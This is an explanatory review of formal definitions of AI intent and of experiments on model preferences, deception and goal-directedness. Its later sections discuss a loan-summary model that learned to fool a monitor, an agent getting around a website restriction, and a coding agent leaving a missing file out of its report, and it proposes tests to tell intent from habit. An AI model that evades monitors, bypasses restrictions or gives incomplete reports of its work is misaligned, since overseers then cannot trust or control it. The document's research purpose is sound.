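Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe an agent by its beliefs about causes and effects and by the utility, or value, it attaches to each outcome. They assume that it does whatever has the highest expected utility. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason left to prefer its act once that outcome was certain anyway. Let $U(a)$ be the expected utility of act $a$, and let $U(a' \mid O_a)$ be the expected utility of another act $a'$ when outcome $O$ stays as $a$ would have made it. The agent intends to affect $O$ by doing $a$ if, for some alternative $a'$,

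$$U(a' \mid O_a) \geq U(a)$$

Suppose that sending the reminder lowers the assistant's utility by 1, that payment raises it by 10, and that the customer will pay only if reminded. The reminder also takes up the last free space in the customer's inbox, which doesn't matter to the assistant.

| Situation | Send | Don't send | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing guaranteed | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 | Send |
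| Payment guaranteed | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 | Don't send |
| Full inbox guaranteed | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 | Send |

The assistant therefore intended the payment. Filling the inbox was a side effect, even if the assistant foresaw it.

In a real office, a full inbox might also block the reminder. The assistant would then have no reason to send it, and an observer could wrongly conclude that it had wanted to fill the inbox. An experimenter has to fix one outcome without changing the act's other effects, which is harder to do in practice than in a formula.

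An act can also have several reasons. If the reminder would get two invoices paid, each worth 10, sending it is worth 19. If one payment were guaranteed anyway, not sending the reminder would be worth only 10, so the assistant would still send it. If both were guaranteed, not sending it would be worth 20, so the assistant would not send it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the reason for the act, and they count every outcome in that set as intended. The full inbox is not in the set because guaranteeing the two payments is enough to remove the reason.

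Which outcomes count as intended depends on the alternatives being compared. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both outcomes. If the alternative is another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her.

What an agent intends also depends on how finely we divide up events. Suppose a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting a man will stop it before it kills five others. The bystander intends only the collision if we treat it and the man's death as separate events, but also intends the death if we treat them as one. Someone testing a sales chatbot must similarly decide whether a customer's false belief and her purchase are separate outcomes.

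In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found a problem in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner go from intending to affect something to intending a particular result. They imagine a video recommendation app that gains from the time people spend watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the app but not one it can cause. Under the earlier definition, the app intends the user to watch only when she falls asleep, because that is the best result it considers possible. Ward and colleagues require the agent to believe that its decision causes the result, which gives the sensible answer that the app intends the watching it causes.

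### Trying the test on trained systems

Nobody can look up a trained system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes what the agent does. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that finds the best course of action under every change to its situation and switches only when it gains by switching. Other systems can meet the behavioural definition very easily. A thermostat would meet it, because it leaves the heating off when the sun has already warmed the room.

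Researchers have tested for intent in agents that others had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right to collect a coin. During training, one agent had always found the coin at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin hadn't been its reason for running there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when a coin was in front of it. When the coin was at the end, the two agents had seemed equally interested in it.

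Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. They instructed it to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user suggested a banana, it agreed and stopped hinting. It kept hinting when the user suggested an apple instead, which makes it less likely that naming any fruit at all would have stopped the hints.

Another trial was harder to interpret. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When he named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until he named the explosive, or that the name made avoiding harm more important to it than being helpful. A learned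 reaction to the name would also explain the refusal. A control in which the user names the explosive without claiming to know how to make it would show whether the name was enough to cause the refusal.

### Whether models rank outcomes consistently

These tests look at one outcome at a time. If a model has goals of its own, its choices among many outcomes should also fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a score $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ to each outcome, so that the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

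$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should prefer $x$ about 84 percent of the time.

The scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the rate fell below 1 percent in the largest models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time.

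Some choices depended on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues regard this as a learned way of expressing indifference, like a shopper always taking the can on the left. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and the fitted scores then predict the model's other choices much better. But averaging would also help if the models had a bias towards one letter that showed whenever their preference was weak. The better fit therefore supports averaging but doesn't prove that the models were expressing indifference.

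Rewording the question, translating it into other languages or adding typing errors made little difference to how GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked the options overall, though some individual choices could have reversed without changing the overall rankings much. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a more demanding check, which changes the description of an option itself, such as "100 individuals are saved". If a model changes its choice when only the description changes, it is responding to something other than the outcome.

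Fitting the scores also means treating every inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds structure in the inconsistencies that noise doesn't explain. In dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b ranked some blocks of options in ways that didn't fit its overall order, even when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed. A model might, for example, rank some cases by the number of lives and others by age. People also weigh different things in different cases, so the finding doesn't rule out goals, but it counts against explaining all of a model's choices by one fixed goal.

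Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, tested whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 of the original statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model should prefer a more desirable version to a given statement at least as often as it prefers a less desirable version to that statement. They counted the cases in which a model's preference never fell as the versions improved.

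| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The 16 configurations averaged 59.5 percent. The models could tell which of two versions of the same statement was better, preferring it 97.3 percent of the time when the researchers asked them to compare the two directly. Written reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model but not GLM-4.5, and the full GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini.

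Even one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure under this measure, although most of the curves rose fairly steadily. A model that doesn't respond to the improvements at all still passes, because a flat line never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its choices showed a reliable upward trend less often than any other model's (in 58 percent of comparisons). Some of its apparent coherence may therefore come from responding little to the improvements.

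### Preferences that don't motivate

A model can rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring them about. Mazeika and colleagues' question about the painting doesn't test this, because the model only states a preference in another form. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models their preferred outcomes as rewards for good work. They first worked out how seven models ranked outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities or adopting various policies. These rankings predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used to fit them.

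Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome was sometimes high in that model's ranking and sometimes low. Other models judged pairs of entries without being shown the sponsor's promise.

| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
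|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95 percent interval for the first row runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so a preferred outcome made no detectable difference. A direct appeal improved the models' work, so they were able to write better. Letting them reason first didn't change the result on the essays.

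In terms of the invoice example, the payment appears in the assistant's ranking but doesn't affect whether it sends the reminder. But a model might also show no effect because it doesn't believe in the sponsor, or because it is already trying as hard as it will without a direct instruction. The result for harmful outcomes also shows that the sponsor's promise could affect the writing. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so a learned reluctance would explain this result without any weighing of outcomes. Their experiment counts against using stated rankings as evidence of intent, but leaves open whether models pursue goals in tasks where they can act.

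### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

One way to measure goal-directedness is to compare an agent's actions with those of an agent that pursues the goal perfectly. If the shortest route to a door takes ten steps and the agent takes eleven, the door is a plausible goal. If the agent takes forty, it may have another goal or be bad at finding its way.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first tests what the agent can do. The researchers then alter the agent's surroundings and give it tasks with several goals, including some that matter only as steps towards others. They also use probes to look for information about the task in the agent's activations. Suppose an agent usually fetches a key to open a door. If it walks straight through when the door is already open, the key was only a means. If it fetches the key anyway, it may have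 learned a fixed routine. Such tests still depend on the experimenter thinking of the right goal, because an agent that looks inefficient at reaching the door may be very efficient at pursuing a different goal.

### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

We can often work out what people believe from what they do, because we know roughly what they want. A woman who runs towards a bus stop probably believes that a bus is about to leave. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, say that knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions often lets us infer the third. With animals, we can usually guess that the desire comes from hunger or fear. We are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires, and in a plain conversation its only actions are its words.

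Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a sofa is fireproof when it isn't. Several explanations predict this statement. The chatbot may know the truth and want the sale, or it may want to help and be mistaken about the sofa. It may also have learned to describe all furniture in reassuring terms, or it may be treating the conversation as a story in which it plays a salesman.

Smith and colleagues show that such ambiguities affect real experiments. In a test of honesty, the prompt cast the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it also described its own posture and expression as a novelist would, so it probably took the request as an invitation to write fiction. In another test, Gemini was told in its prompt that it was Qwen, a competing model. Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise, and the researchers think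 the prompt may have changed what it believed. If so, its statement that it was Qwen would be false but not a lie.

Deceptive behaviour can also be a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare a poker player who bluffs with a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. The owner wrongly believes that the dog needs the toilet, but the dog may have no idea what the owner believes. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, the whining is more likely to be a reflex. Smith and colleagues raise the same question about a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning them. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, but Smith and colleagues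 think it more likely just picked up a habit of describing some applicants harshly.

Changing the prompt can help distinguish these explanations. If the office assistant stops sending reminders whenever the word "paid" appears, it should also stop when a message says the customer has paid a different invoice, but if it is trying to get this invoice paid, it should continue. However, a new prompt can change a model's beliefs, its goals and whether it thinks it is playing a part, all at once. Written reasoning that states an intention to deceive is good evidence, though a model may also deceive without writing down its reasons. Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents whose actions can contradict their words. If the chatbot told the customer the sofa was fireproof but ordered a flammability warning for it, an honest mistake would be much less likely.

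### Working around a restriction

An AI agent collecting figures from a website might find that a restriction blocks its access and work around it instead of stopping. Its operators might call this action unintended because they didn't want it, but that wouldn't settle whether the agent intended it.

Researchers could compare the explanations safely by repeating the task on a closed copy of the website.

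| Explanation | Why the agent worked around the restriction | What to change | What the agent should then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | It was a means of finishing the task | Give the agent the result it was trying to get | Leave the restriction alone |
| Learned habit | Training had rewarded trying again after any obstacle | Give the agent the result it was trying to get | Try to get past the restriction anyway |
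| Role play | The agent took the website for part of an exercise | Add strong evidence that real people use the site | Stop at the restriction |
| Error | The agent didn't recognise the restriction | State the restriction plainly | Stop at the restriction |

The last two changes could also stop an agent that knew what it was doing, since a plainer warning gives it a stronger reason to obey. Researchers could check whether it knew by stopping separate runs just before the workaround and asking the agent whether the site is real and what the restriction forbids. If it nearly always answers correctly, error and role play become less likely explanations.

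The behaviour in the first row would be evidence that the agent meant to get past the restriction, because an agent that intends an end also intends its means. It wouldn't show that the agent wanted to defy the people who set the restriction. To test for that, researchers could add a permitted and equally easy route to the same result. An agent that cares only about the result and the rules would have no reason to avoid that route.

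### Leaving out an obstacle

Suppose a coding agent can't finish part of its work because a file is missing, and its report to the user doesn't mention the file. Suppose also that it leaves out such obstacles less often when its developers tell it to report them.

A model that meant to mislead would leave the missing file out of its report so that the user believed the work was complete. But a model might also leave it out from a learned habit of writing reports that sound finished, because people or automatic graders had preferred them, without representing what the user would believe. Or the model might be playing the role of a confident contractor, or treating the missing file as a flaw in an artificial exercise. It might also have made an error and lost track of the problem before writing the report.

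The effect of the developers' instruction would fit all of these explanations. An instruction can remind a forgetful model to keep notes, replace a habit, change the role the model is playing, or give it a reason to be candid. Habit would be the simplest explanation, because nothing yet indicates that the omissions depend on what the user would come to believe.

One test would be to ask the model for two reports, one for the user and one for a technical log that the user will never see. This would be better than telling the model that the user already knows about the missing file, because even an honest model would then have no need to mention it. A model that wants to hide the missing file from the user could still record it in the log. A model with a general habit of writing tidy reports would tend to omit it from both, as would one that had forgotten it. Asking directly whether anything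 had blocked the work would help to separate the last two, since only the model with the habit should readily name the file.

A model might also leave the missing file out of its report to the user because it considers the file a technical detail. To test this, researchers could vary whether admitting the problem lowers the model's score. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model omits the file in 30 of 100 runs under both conditions. That would fit a habit. If it omits the file in 5 of 100 runs when an admission doesn't affect its score and in 60 of 100 when an admission lowers it, concealment becomes a much more likely explanation. To check for role play, researchers could repeat both conditions in a realistic project in which someone plainly depends on the file.
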